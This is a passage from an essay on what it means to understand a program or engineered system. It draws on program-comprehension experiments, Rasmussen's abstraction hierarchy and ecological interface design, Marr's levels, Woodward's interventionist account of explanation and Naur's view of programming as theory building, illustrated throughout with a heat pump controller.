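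Burkhardt and colleagues gave 30 experts and 21 novices a 550-line object-oriented program in C++ that managed the staff, students and courses of a small university. The novices were advanced students with experience in other languages. Everyone studied the program for 35 minutes and then answered 54 yes-or-no questions. For the next 90 minutes, some participants wrote comments for a future maintainer, while others reused parts of the code to build a program for a small library. Then they all answered another 54 questions.

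The experts answered 75.9 per cent of the questions about the situation model correctly, and the novices 68.8 per cent. On the program model, the two groups scored almost the same, at 59.7 and 58.9 per cent. The researchers assumed that everyone knew how a university works, so the experts' advantage on the situation model probably came from their programming experience. Relating code to the world therefore seems to be partly a programming skill, which counts against the claim that object-oriented code makes this easy for everyone.

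The task also made a difference. Novices who wrote comments improved only from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent on the situation model, but those who built the library program improved from 63.0 to 75.2 per cent, about level with the experts on the same task (75.5 per cent). These novices did not improve on the program model. The group had only ten people, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But Burkhardt and colleagues reasonably conclude that novices can build a good situation model when their task requires one, even if they do not do so spontaneously.

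### What counts as understanding a program

Comparing the two models is harder than comparing experts with novices. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck's *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* appears to be an earlier paper on the same experiment. It concluded that the situation model was stronger than the program model even at an early stage, which would have been the opposite of Pennington's result. The fuller paper withdraws the comparison, because nobody knows whether the questions about the two models were equally difficult.

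The same objection weakens the ranking of errors in Pennington's first study, from 15 per cent on operations to 34 per cent on function. It doesn't affect her recognition test. It applies less strongly to her comparison before and after the modification, because she matched the two lists of questions, but matched lists can still differ in difficulty. Burkhardt and colleagues also matched their two questionnaires, and one was still harder than the other in the first phase.

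Pennington could not tell whether control flow comes first because people naturally think that way or because the languages and the programmers' training emphasised it. Language seems to matter. FORTRAN programmers did better on control flow and COBOL programmers on data flow, perhaps because COBOL programs often list the steps of a loop away from the instruction that starts it. Her second study used only the top and bottom quarters of her programmers, which made differences in strategy easier to see but left out the middle half. Even the 550 lines of C++ were few by industrial standards.

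A more basic difficulty is that these researchers disagreed about what it means to understand a program. Pennington measured how well people could answer questions from memory, and she cautions that they might not have made the same errors at work, where they could look things up. In Brooks's theory, as Vans and colleagues summarise it, understanding is complete when a programmer has a full hierarchy of hypotheses about the program, down to ones she can check against the code or its documentation. Vans and colleagues themselves require only that a maintainer understand enough to find a fault and correct it without breaking anything else, and they say that this understanding will always be partial for large software. A maintainer who relies heavily on the program listing could meet this standard but do badly on Pennington's questions.

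The standard of Vans and colleagues is closest to the fourth question, how to change a system safely, but the experiments did not test it directly. Pennington analysed her programmers' answers and summaries, not whether their modifications worked. Most participants in the C++ experiment ran out of time before finishing their task.

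## Describing a system from its purpose down to its parts

The best programmers in Pennington's study moved back and forth between the program's code and the cables and buildings it dealt with. People who repair or run machines similarly move between what a machine is for and what it is made of. Lorin recounts that in the mid-1970s Jens Rasmussen studied how technicians found faults in electronic devices. Rasmussen later gave the name "abstraction hierarchy" to his five levels for describing a system.

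In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) address a practical problem in the control room, where operators face thousands of instruments and hundreds of alarms when something goes wrong in a plant. They argue that a plant has no complexity of its own, because complexity depends on how someone describes it. Even a simple object becomes complex under a microscope. An operator who can switch to a coarser description therefore has an easier problem, as long as the description suits the task.

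| Level | What it describes | The heat pump and its room |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for, and within what limits | Keep the room at about 19 to 21 °C without wearing out the compressor |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances, for example of energy or mass | Heat enters from the pump and leaves through walls and windows, and the difference warms or cools the room; after a stop, the refrigerant's two pressures even out |
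| Generalised function | Standard functions, whatever equipment performs them | Heating, storing heat, measuring temperature, delaying a restart |
| Physical function | What the actual components do, and their limitations | The compressor squeezes refrigerant, the chip compares readings and counts minutes, the relay opens and closes |
| Physical form | Shape, material and location | The sensor's position, the relay's wiring, the thickness of the walls |

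Every row describes the whole system, but the analyst decides what the whole system includes. If she drew the boundary around the controller, the description would leave out the compressor and, with it, the reason for the five-minute wait. Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, relays the advice to draw the boundary where only weak influences cross it.

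### Ends above, means below

The levels are linked as ends and means. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) explain that a person can start at any level to see what is there, then look one level up for why it is there and one level down for how it comes about. Suppose someone wants to understand the delayed restart. She finds the reason one level up, where the pressures need time to even out, and the method one level down, where the chip counts minutes. If she starts with the counting instead, the delay is the reason for it.

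An end can have several means. For example, a pressure switch could delay the restart instead of a timer. A means can also serve more than one end, as the relay serves both the heating and the delay.

Moving up a level removes detail, but Rasmussen and Lind stress that it also adds information about how the functions below work together. In a designed system, this information comes from the purpose. So nobody could fill in the table from the bottom row alone, which fits Kroes's argument that a thing's structure does not determine its function.

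### Means are not parts

The hierarchy is different from the division of a whole into parts, though people often confuse the two. The relay is part of the controller, but it is a means of switching the pump. Rasmussen and Lind call the division into parts aggregation (or decomposition, when going downwards) and distinguish it from abstraction. Dividing a plant into subsystems, then components, then nuts and bolts adds detail at each step, but every item can still be a physical object. Moving from nuts and bolts to energy flows requires different concepts.

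How abstractly we describe a system and how much of it we describe can vary separately, but they are easy to confuse because people tend to change both at once. Someone thinking about purpose usually has the whole plant in mind, and someone thinking about materials usually has one component in mind. But a description can be divided into parts without becoming less abstract. At the level of abstract function, a room's heat loss divides into losses through the walls, windows and gaps around the door, and none of these is a component of the heating system.

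According to Amelink, analysts often draw a grid with the levels of abstraction down the side and a single division into parts across the top. Many then fill in the diagonal and leave the corners empty. In Rasmussen's original view, however, each level normally has its own division into parts.

### Explaining success and failure

When the householder moved the temperature sensor, he changed only the physical form of the system. The sensor still worked, but it now responded to the warm-air outlet and the draughty door (physical function), so the controller no longer had a measurement of the room's temperature (generalised function). Heat arrived in short bursts (abstract function), and eventually the compressor failed and nothing warmed the room (functional purpose). This explanation follows the causes from the bottom level upwards.

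An explanation of why the system normally works starts with its purpose. The room should stay warm, so the system has to replace the heat that escapes. That requires a source of heat and a way of measuring temperature, which is why there is a compressor, and a sensor in a spot that represents the room. A leak or a corroded contact can't be derived this way because it serves no purpose. Rasmussen and Lind take this contrast between normal operation and faults from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

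Someone looking for a fault has to compare what the parts do with what they should do, so she needs both explanations. Rasmussen and Lind recommend starting at the top, partly because the most urgent decisions are made there. The operator first judges whether the plant should shut down for safety, then whether other equipment can take over, and only then looks for the component that caused the trouble. At each step down, she can ignore anything unrelated to the problem.

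Rasmussen and Lind say that their levels closely match the descriptions in verbal protocols, records of what people say as they work. Amelink cites Rasmussen's related finding that formal reasoning tends to stay within one level while practical reasoning moves between levels. Such records are good evidence that people change levels but weaker evidence for these five levels in particular, since an analyst who started with four or six might have sorted the same remarks differently.

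### The hierarchy as a display

Traditional control rooms make it hard to move between levels because each sensor has its own dial and nothing shows how the readings are related. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying a pair of shoelaces by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe and has to watch 15 meters, which give three coordinates for each lace, each arm and the shoe. She would have trouble noticing that a lace had snapped. Plant operators cope by picking out a few convenient readings that usually accompany a certain state of the plant. Rasmussen and Lind say this is very efficient, but that the same readings can mislead when a fault changes how the plant behaves.

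Vicente and Rasmussen propose an alternative called ecological interface design. The designer uses the abstraction hierarchy to decide what to display, and draws the relations between quantities as shapes so that operators can see them rather than work them out. Operators can also act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a valve's pointer.

They apply these principles to DURESS, a computer simulation of a small plant with two heated reservoirs. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either reservoir. The operator has to keep one at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each. Two equations describe a reservoir at the level of abstract function:

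dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

T = E / (V ρ c)

V is the volume of water, W_in and W_out are the masses flowing in and out per second, and ρ is the density of water. T is the temperature, E is the stored heat, and c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. In the first equation, the volume grows when more water flows in than out. In the second, the temperature falls when the same heat is spread through more water. So an operator who opens a valve to raise the water level will cool the reservoir unless the heater warms the incoming cold water enough to compensate.

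No redesign could remove that side effect, because it follows from what temperature is. Adjusting a stream for one reservoir can also disturb the flow to the other reservoir. The designers could have avoided this second side effect by giving each reservoir its own stream, but then neither stream could take over if the other failed. Anyone who wants to change the plant needs to know which side effects are unavoidable and which result from a useful design choice.

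The ecological display draws the water balance as a funnel whose side slants when inflow and outflow differ. A diagonal line connects the stored heat with the temperature, and its slope depends on the volume. If the temperature strays, the operator first checks the slope of the diagonal. If it has changed, the trouble is in the water balance. If not, she checks the energy balance to see whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, she checks whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible. At a lower level, a valve that is set to open but has no flow through it is probably blocked. An ordinary piping diagram of the same plant shows the target temperatures, the settings and the layout, but leaves out the two levels in between, which contain the flows and balances.

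### Do the displays help?

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment with DURESS II, a version of this simulation. One group used an ecological display and the other used a more traditional piping and instrumentation diagram. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. At the end, each group switched to the other's display. Overall, people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, but individuals differed substantially.

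Some of the differences may come from how people used the display. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, review six-month studies in which students worked with an ecological display without initial training. Some students did not think actively about what they saw and gained only shallow knowledge. The researchers had tracked learning through instructions the students wrote for controlling the system, which the students may have tidied up in hindsight.

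Borst and colleagues ran a two-day experiment in which 16 aerospace students learned five standard ways of keeping two aircraft apart and thought aloud as they worked. Half also trained with an ecological display, which showed the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. When the researchers took this display away, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they handled conflicts, but the students who had used it reasoned more laboriously and considered goals beyond avoiding conflicts. The researchers see this as a sign that such displays can help in the early stages of deep learning. Laborious reasoning can also be a sign of confusion, however, and groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate difference in performance.

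Evidence from other fields is also favourable. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* reports that experienced army officers did significantly better on six of seven measures with an ecological display.

None of these comparisons shows that the hierarchy itself made the difference. In DURESS, the ecological display contains more information than a piping diagram and also presents it in a different form, so either could explain the benefit. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that analysis settles what a display should contain, and that experiments only help to decide what it should look like.

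The hierarchy also suits some jobs better than others. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) points out that pilots do little diagnosis. After a mechanical failure, they reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, look for somewhere to land and leave the rest to mechanics. Pilots also have to coordinate their actions over the next few seconds with plans for the next few hours. The five levels do not distinguish between short and long time spans, so the paper proposes adding an ordering by time.

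### Lind's objections

Lind, Rasmussen's co-author on *Coping with complexity*, later criticised the hierarchy in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). He argues that the meaning of the levels and of the links between them is vague, and that analysts should stop committing to a fixed number of levels.

The definitions of the levels are vague enough that people have placed control loops at two different levels. Rasmussen and Lind's chart lists them under generalised function. Lorin, applying the hierarchy to a system that delivers new versions of software, lists them under abstract function and puts building blocks such as a queue and a database under generalised function. Both choices seem reasonable, and the definitions don't settle which is right. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of ecological interface design since 1992 and also found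 variation in how people had used the framework.

Lind also finds the word "function" ambiguous. Amelink reports that he distinguishes a coin's function by convention, which is its monetary value, from a pump's ability to move water. In a designed system, the first kind of function concerns the reason for the design and the second concerns the resulting behaviour, but the hierarchy does not separate them. The hierarchy also cannot represent means and ends that form a circle. For example, the controller's decisions depend on the room's temperature, which depends on the pump, which depends on the controller's decisions. An analyst who tries to draw this feedback as means and ends never reaches a top level.

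Amelink replies that Rasmussen did not insist on five levels or on particular labels for them. This is a fair answer to the objection about a fixed number, but it makes the vagueness worse, because the result is harder to check when analysts have more freedom to choose their levels. Lind concedes that making the levels more precise will reduce the range of systems they fit.

For control systems, Lind suggests two linked hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control. The five-minute rule would belong to the control hierarchy, while the purpose of the rule would belong to the process hierarchy, which includes the compressor. Amelink takes a similar approach in designing a system of small unmanned aircraft. He uses a separate hierarchy for each control problem, from keeping an aircraft in the air to navigating and carrying out missions, and nests them so that each builds on the one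 below.

Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, adapted the hierarchy for written specifications, which she calls intent specifications. Their levels run from the system's purpose through its design principles and required behaviour to the detailed design and the code. Links between the levels connect decisions to their reasons. Leveson's levels are easier to tell apart than Rasmussen's because they only have to fit one kind of document. In such a specification, the programmer could have followed a link from the line she wanted to delete to the compressor, if someone had recorded that link. After four case studies, Amelink likewise concluded that the hierarchy can organise knowledge about a system but cannot supply it.

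### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a scientist who studied vision, proposed a shorter scheme in 1982 for anything that processes information. He complained that people had long treated a program that performs a task as if it were a theory of the task. To understand such a device completely, in his view, a person has to understand it at three levels, which Amelink sets out as follows:

- **Computation:** what the goal of the computation is, why it is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for achieving it.
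- **Algorithm:** how the device represents its input and output, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
- **Implementation:** how the hardware carries this out.

The heat pump controller's computation uses temperature readings and the time since the last stop to determine whether to run the pump, so as to keep the room warm and protect the compressor. Its algorithm compares the readings with two stored temperatures and checks a timer. Its implementation is a chip and a relay. Using Marr's scheme would have revealed the programmer's mistake, which was to assume that she understood the computation because she understood the algorithm thoroughly.

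Amelink thinks that Rasmussen's questions of why, what and how also connect Marr's levels, which seems right. He also thinks that Marr's algorithm strongly resembles Rasmussen's abstract function, but this is doubtful for the heat pump. The controller's algorithm contains no heat balance, and the room gains and loses heat by the same laws whatever algorithm the controller uses. Marr's levels describe the controller, while Rasmussen's can also include the room and the compressor.

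Both schemes cover how a system works and much of what it does, although Marr's cannot be used to predict how quickly the room will cool. They only partly explain why the designers made it that way. Marr asks why a computation is appropriate, but not why the designers preferred one algorithm or chip to another. Rasmussen's hierarchy connects each part with the ends it serves, but has no place for the alternatives the designers rejected. It also does not easily accommodate reasons unrelated to the system's use, such as W&T Avery's wish for a shop scale that was cheaper to assemble.

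Marr's scheme leaves out how to change the system safely. The hierarchy is more useful for this, because someone who wants to alter a part can follow the links upwards to see what else the change might affect. The programmer could have followed them from the delayed restart to the compressor and realized that she must not simply delete the rule. She could not have learned from the links alone whether a delay of three minutes would do instead of five.

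## Understanding why as knowing what would have been different

Someone who asks whether a three-minute delay would do instead of a five-minute one is asking what would happen if the controller were different. Woodward (2000) builds a theory of explanation around such questions in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. In his view, to explain an outcome is to show how it would change if the things it depends on changed. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence. One thing counterfactually depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. The theory also suggests what understanding why something is the case ("understanding-why") might be, as opposed to merely knowing that it is. Here "why" refers to causes rather than a designer's reasons.

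In Carl Hempel's older theory, a person explains an outcome by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances. For example, when a gas heats up in a rigid container, she can deduce the new pressure from the ideal gas law. Woodward agrees that this is an explanation, but only because she can use the same law to work out the pressure at another temperature or in a larger container. He illustrates the point with an example from Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, so Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either.

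### Interventions and invariance

Some true statements about what would be different don't explain anything. When the air pressure falls, a barometer falls and a storm follows. Someone who has never heard of air pressure can still correctly say that if the barometer were rising, there would be no storm. Woodward imagines moving the barometer's dial to randomly chosen positions and nailing it there. This wouldn't affect whether storms occur, so the barometer reading doesn't explain them.

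Nailing the dial in place is an intervention, which is an idealised experimental manipulation. Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention that tests whether X affects Y:

- It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- According to the relation under test, Y should change as a result.
- It affects Y only through X, if at all.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y, except for those on the path through X.

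Suppose an installer moves the heat pump's two switching temperatures further apart and insulates the walls on the same visit. If the pump then starts less often, she can't tell how much of the change is due to the new settings, because the insulation also affects how fast the room cools. An intervention does not have to be possible in practice. Newton's law describes what would happen to falling objects if someone doubled the mass of the earth, even though nobody can.

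Woodward's definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so he concedes that it can't reduce causation to something more basic. But the definition isn't harmfully circular, because to find out whether X affects Y, an experimenter needs to know about the other causes of Y but not whether X is one of them, just as in a controlled experiment.

A relation is invariant under a change if it still holds when the change occurs. According to Woodward, a relation can explain something only if it is invariant under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates, and invariance under other changes is not enough. His examples include the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would have stayed true whoever was leading China, but not if someone had put a penny in the pocket.

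A relation can be explanatory without holding under every intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law stops holding when the spring breaks.

### How often the heat pump starts

Suppose that the room warms by 4 °C an hour while the heat pump is on and cools by 2 °C an hour while it is off. The gap between the two switching temperatures, called the switching band, is b degrees wide. The room then takes b/4 hours to warm across the band and b/2 hours to cool back, so a full cycle lasts 3b/4 hours. The number of starts in a day, N, is therefore:

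N = 24 / (3b/4) = 32/b

The pump starts 16 times a day with the usual band of 2 °C and 80 times with a band of 0.4 °C. The five-minute rule doesn't affect either number, because the room takes an hour to cool by 2 °C and 12 minutes to cool by 0.4 °C.

The rule determines the cycle length when the band is narrower than 1/6 °C, which is how far the room cools in five minutes. The pump then has to stay off for the full five minutes, even after the room has cooled below the lower switching temperature, and it needs another two and a half minutes to warm the room up again. Each cycle therefore lasts seven and a half minutes however narrow the band is, so the pump starts 192 times a day.

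| Switching band | Starts a day according to 32/b | Actual starts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 16 | 16 |
| 0.4 °C | 80 | 80 |
| 1/6 °C | 192 | 192 |
| 0.1 °C | 320 | 192 |
| 0.05 °C | 640 | 192 |

Someone who knows only the formula would expect halving the band from 0.1 to 0.05 °C to double the number of starts, but the number would not change. The formula is invariant under interventions that set the band between 1/6 °C and a few degrees, but not under interventions that make the band narrower than that. Within that range, the formula explains the number of starts because a person can use it to increase or decrease that number.

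### Deeper explanations

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the range of invariance to measure how deep an explanation is. An explanation is deeper if it relies on a relation that holds under a wider range of interventions, because a person can then answer more questions about what would have been different. For the heat pump, a formula that includes the limit is deeper than 32/b:

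N = 32 / max(b, 1/6)

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The formula is right for every band in the table, but it doesn't explain the numbers 32 and 1/6, which would both change if the weather or the timer changed. Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one relation can be more invariant than another. They think the most fundamental is turning a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, but only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they can also be used to calculate how long the same fall would take on Mars.

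The heat pump's background conditions are the warming rate h, the cooling rate c and the wait w, measured in hours. With these as variables, the formula becomes:

N = 24 / [(1/h + 1/c) × max(b, c × w)]

Someone who knows this formula can say what would happen if the wait were three minutes instead of five. With a very narrow band, the pump would start up to 320 times a day instead of 192. With the usual band of 2 °C, it would still start 16 times.

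She can also allow for the weather. Suppose the pump would warm the room by 6 °C an hour if no heat escaped, whatever the temperature outside. If the room cools by 2 °C an hour with the pump off, it warms by 4 °C an hour with the pump on. The pump starts 10 times on a mild day, when the room cools by only 1 °C an hour, and 18 times when the room cools by 3 °C an hour. When the room cools by 5 °C an hour, the pump starts only 10 times, because it has to run for two hours at a stretch. The formula 32/b gives 16 starts on all of these days.

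A relation is not deeper just because it applies to more things. If a thousand identical rooms had the same heat pump, 32/b would be true of all of them, but nobody would understand any one of them better. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this by joining Galileo's law to a law about gases. The combined law applies to more things than Galileo's law but adds nothing about what the duration of a fall depends on.

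Depth can also conflict with accuracy. Hitchcock and Woodward mention an older school of economics that described institutions accurately but explained little, while more recent theory explains more by leaving out details of particular firms and markets. Similarly, a record of last winter's starts might predict next winter's starts better than the long formula does.

An explanation that is deep for one outcome may be useless for another. The long formula covers the number of starts but has no variable for pressure, so it can't be used to predict whether the compressor would survive a three-minute wait. That requires knowing how damage to the compressor depends on the pressures when it restarts.

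In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the early versions of this theory can't show that high-level explanations are ever better than explanations in fine physical detail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the objection, a person with the finer description can always answer more questions about what would have been different. A description of every atom in the room and the relay would then be deeper than the heat pump formula.

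In later work, Woodward points out that coarse quantities can make fine ones irrelevant to an outcome. Once someone knows the band, the two rates and the wait, the positions of the atoms make practically no further difference to the number of starts. This is a good reason to leave the atoms out, but it shows only that the formula is sufficient, not that it is deeper. According to the entry, low-level detail can also hide a pattern. For example, any one carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most.

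### Knowing the cause without understanding

On a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, a person understands why something happened if she knows its cause. Duncan Pritchard disagrees. In his example, a house burns down and the fire chief tells the family's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy knows the cause, since he heard it from a reliable source, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down.

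Alison Hills gives a similar example from ethics. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone accepts this on the word of a reliable authority. She may still be unable to draw relevant distinctions or reach correct conclusions about similar cases, such as eating fish or animals raised in better conditions. Hills holds that this person knows the reason but lacks abilities that understanding requires.

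In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm defends the traditional view by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. He compares them with two ways of knowing that 207 + 86 = 293. A person can accept the sum because a calculator shows it, or see that the answer could not be anything else. Similarly, the boy can simply accept what the fire chief tells him, or grasp that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. Grimm thinks this grasp is itself knowledge of the cause and gives the boy some understanding, though less than the fire chief has.

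Grimm supports this with the case of a cook whose eyes water when she chops onions. She understands why they are watering, though a chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions understands it better. If the cook had no understanding because she lacks the chemistry, the chemist might have none either, because he lacks the underlying physics. Grimm also suspects that if the boy grasped nothing about how the fire depended on the wiring, he would not really believe the chief and could only repeat his words.

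Grimm's reply sets a low threshold for understanding. The boy can say what would have happened without the fault, but he can't say whether a fuse would have prevented the fire. Hitchcock and Woodward make a related criticism of David Lewis's theory of explanation, that knowing only that one event caused another lets a person answer only one question about what would have been different. Pritchard could reasonably reserve the word "understand" for people who can answer several. But he and Grimm agree about what the boy can and can't do, so their disagreement is largely about where to set the threshold.

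Testimony can give someone an understanding of why something happened if it lets him work out what would have been different in other circumstances. If an installer tells a householder that the pump is off because of the timer, he learns a cause and little else. If she tells him that the controller waits five minutes after every stop and then starts the pump only if the room is below 19 °C, he can work out what would have happened if the pump had stopped earlier or the room had been warmer, and so he understands why the pump is off.

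Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can understand something without knowing it. In his example, someone in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one. She reads that the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America in the 18th century because of their superior horsemanship, and she can answer many further questions about their dominance. Many philosophers would deny that she knows any of this, because she could easily have picked up a false book, but Kvanvig thinks she still understands it.

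Grimm tentatively accepts that understanding can be lucky in this way, and suggests that knowledge of causes can be too. This rescues the traditional view, but most philosophers think knowledge can't depend on this kind of luck. Luck also matters to anyone who relies on the reader. If a technician had picked up an accurate repair manual by the same sort of luck, she might understand the machine perfectly, but her employer would have no good reason to trust her until someone had checked the manual.

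Some explanations don't cite causes. The heat pump starts 16 times a day because its 90-minute cycle fits into a day 16 times, which is a fact of arithmetic. Grimm covers such cases by using "cause" broadly, for anything on which something else depends. He has no objection to speaking of "knowledge of dependencies" instead.

### A model of what depends on what

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, also bases understanding on dependence, but he considers understanding of a whole phenomenon, such as a machine or an economy. He argues that this requires grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependences that the phenomenon belongs to. The model is comprehensive if it covers much of the network, and accurate if it represents what it covers correctly. How accurate and comprehensive the model must be depends on the context. A physician and an ecologist, for example,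 expect different things of someone who claims to understand human mating.

Such a model also includes what does *not* depend on what. With a band of 2 °C, the number of starts doesn't depend on whether the wait is three minutes or five. Knowing this doesn't explain the number, but on Dellsén's account it can improve understanding of the heat pump. The programmer who deleted the five-minute rule had an accurate model of the controller, but it wasn't comprehensive because it left out the compressor.

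Dellsén uses "grasp" for whatever relation holds between a mind and a model, and leaves it to psychologists to find out what that relation is. His account is therefore more informative about what a person must represent than about what she must be able to do with it.

### Simplifications that are false

All the calculations above assume that the room cools at a constant rate, but a real room loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, so its cooling slows down as it gets colder. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room cools by 2 °C an hour when it is at 20 °C. Cooling from 21 to 19 °C then takes only about three seconds longer than the hour given by the simplified calculation. But if the pump fails at midnight with the room at 20 °C, the simplified calculation gives −4 °C at noon, which is colder than it is outdoors, while the better calculation gives about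 6 °C.

Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding can include falsehoods like this one. Such falsehoods are awkward for anyone who thinks that understanding consists of knowledge, because nobody can know something false. A person who is aware of the simplification poses little difficulty, since she knows that the rate is nearly constant between 19 and 21 °C. But someone who really believes that rooms cool at a constant rate will get the same 16 starts a day from the same reasoning, and it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand at all why the pump starts that often.

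The other accounts can accommodate her more easily. Hitchcock and Woodward only require the relation to be approximately right within some range. Dellsén argues that a false assumption can even increase understanding if it makes the model less accurate but lets it cover much more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the question, since assuming a constant rate helps someone counting starts but harms someone worried about frozen pipes.

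### A table with every answer

Suppose the heat pump's manufacturer publishes a table with the number of starts for every combination of band, warming rate, cooling rate and wait. With a hundred values for each, the table has 100 million rows. A householder can look up how often the pump would start under any of these conditions without knowing the formula, so it's unclear whether he understands why it starts 16 times a day.

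Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a doctored version of Galileo's law that is correct for a few chosen heights and wrong for the heights in between. They compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and conclude that it explains nothing. An explanatory relation has to hold for all small changes around the actual situation. This requirement would rule out a table whose owner had no idea what happens between the rows, but not one so fine that neighbouring rows hardly differ.

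According to Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, a person's degree of understanding depends on how many correct what-if inferences she can draw and how precise they are. If looking up a number counts as an inference, the householder understands the starts about as well as an engineer who knows the formula. Grimm's comparison with the calculator is a reason to think it doesn't count. The householder accepts each row on the manufacturer's authority and doesn't see how the starts depend on the band. If one row had 61 instead of 16, the engineer could work out that it was a misprint, but the householder could suspect one only by comparing that row with others.

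On Dellsén's account, the table also falls short because it leaves out the steps between the settings and the starts. The householder can't use it to find out what would happen if a power cut erased the time of the last stop. The manufacturer could add a column for power cuts, but not for every other thing that might change. Someone who can deal with a change nobody foresaw must be working out the answer rather than looking it up.

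### Correct prediction without the mechanism

In a passage from 1944 that Woodward quotes, the economist Trygve Haavelmo describes testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests might reveal a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver who knew it could keep to any speed she wanted. But Haavelmo would not advise anyone to measure this relation to understand cars, because it leaves the inner mechanism a complete mystery and might stop holding as soon as any working part changes.

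The driver and someone who forecasts storms from a barometer can both predict correctly without knowing a mechanism. But the driver can also change the car's speed with the pedal, whereas the forecaster can't change the weather with the barometer. For Woodward, the pedal's position therefore explains the speed, though only shallowly, because the relation between them is easily changed by a hill, a headwind or clean spark plugs.

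Fragility may not be the whole problem. Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, argues that even a good explanation by Woodward's standards can fail to provide understanding. He adapts an example in which David Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for someone, and as a result that person's grandchildren exist. Siegel compares two ways of filling in the story:

- The letter got the person a job at Cornell. The person met a partner there, they had children, and their children had children.
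- Lewis wrote the letter because the person's dissertation had impressed him. It went to Cornell by post, and an admirer of Lewis was on the committee that hired the person.

Siegel holds that both versions answer the same number of questions about what would have been different, but only the version with the partner makes clear how a letter could lead to grandchildren. He concludes that understanding requires more than an explanation, because a person also has to see how each step leads towards the outcome, as when following a story.

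A defender of Woodward could reply that the two versions answer different questions. Someone who knows about the partner can say what would have happened if the two had never met, and someone who knows about the post can't. Hitchcock and Woodward also agree that adding the steps between a cause and its effect improves an explanation. But Siegel is right that merely counting questions misses the difference. The difference matters for machines too, because the connection can break at any step a person doesn't know about, and she then won't know where to look.

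### Degrees of understanding

All of these philosophers allow that one explanation or one person's understanding can be better than another, but they mean different things by it.

| Account | What makes an explanation deeper or understanding greater |
|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Woodward | The relation behind the explanation holds under a wider range of interventions |
| Ylikoski and Kuorikoski | The person can draw more, and more precise, what-if inferences |
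| Grimm | The person grasps more about how changes in some things would lead to changes in others |
| Dellsén | The person's model of the dependences is more accurate and comprehensive |

None of these is a single scale. Woodward points out that one range of changes is clearly larger than another if it contains all of the other and more. In this sense, the heat pump formula with the five-minute limit is clearly better than 32/b. But the programmer can say how the pump would behave if a line of code were different, the engineer who chose the compressor can say how it would wear if the pressures were different, and neither range contains the other.

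Woodward suggests that in such cases people can compare relations by whether they still hold under the changes that people in each field consider especially important. For an engineered system, which changes are important depends on the job. The engineer understands more of what matters if the job is to shorten the wait, and the programmer does if it is to rewrite the controller's software for a new chip.

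## Knowing the reasons for a design and changing it safely

Someone who wants to shorten the heat pump's five-minute wait needs to know both how the program counts the minutes and what the compressor can tolerate. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argues that programmers who can change a program well have combined such knowledge into what he calls a theory. He considers this theory the main product of programming, and the program text and its documentation secondary.

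### A theory held by people

Naur takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur ascribes three abilities to a programmer who has the theory of a program:

- She can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity in the world that it supports.
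- She can explain why each part is as it is.
- When someone wants the program to do something new, she can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so find a fitting way to add it.

The first ability covers what the program does and how it works, and is similar to how Pennington's best programmers cross-referenced the two. The second and third abilities correspond to the last two of the four questions. Naur treats the abilities as a unit, but a person can have one without another. For example, the engineer who chose the compressor may have the second without the third.

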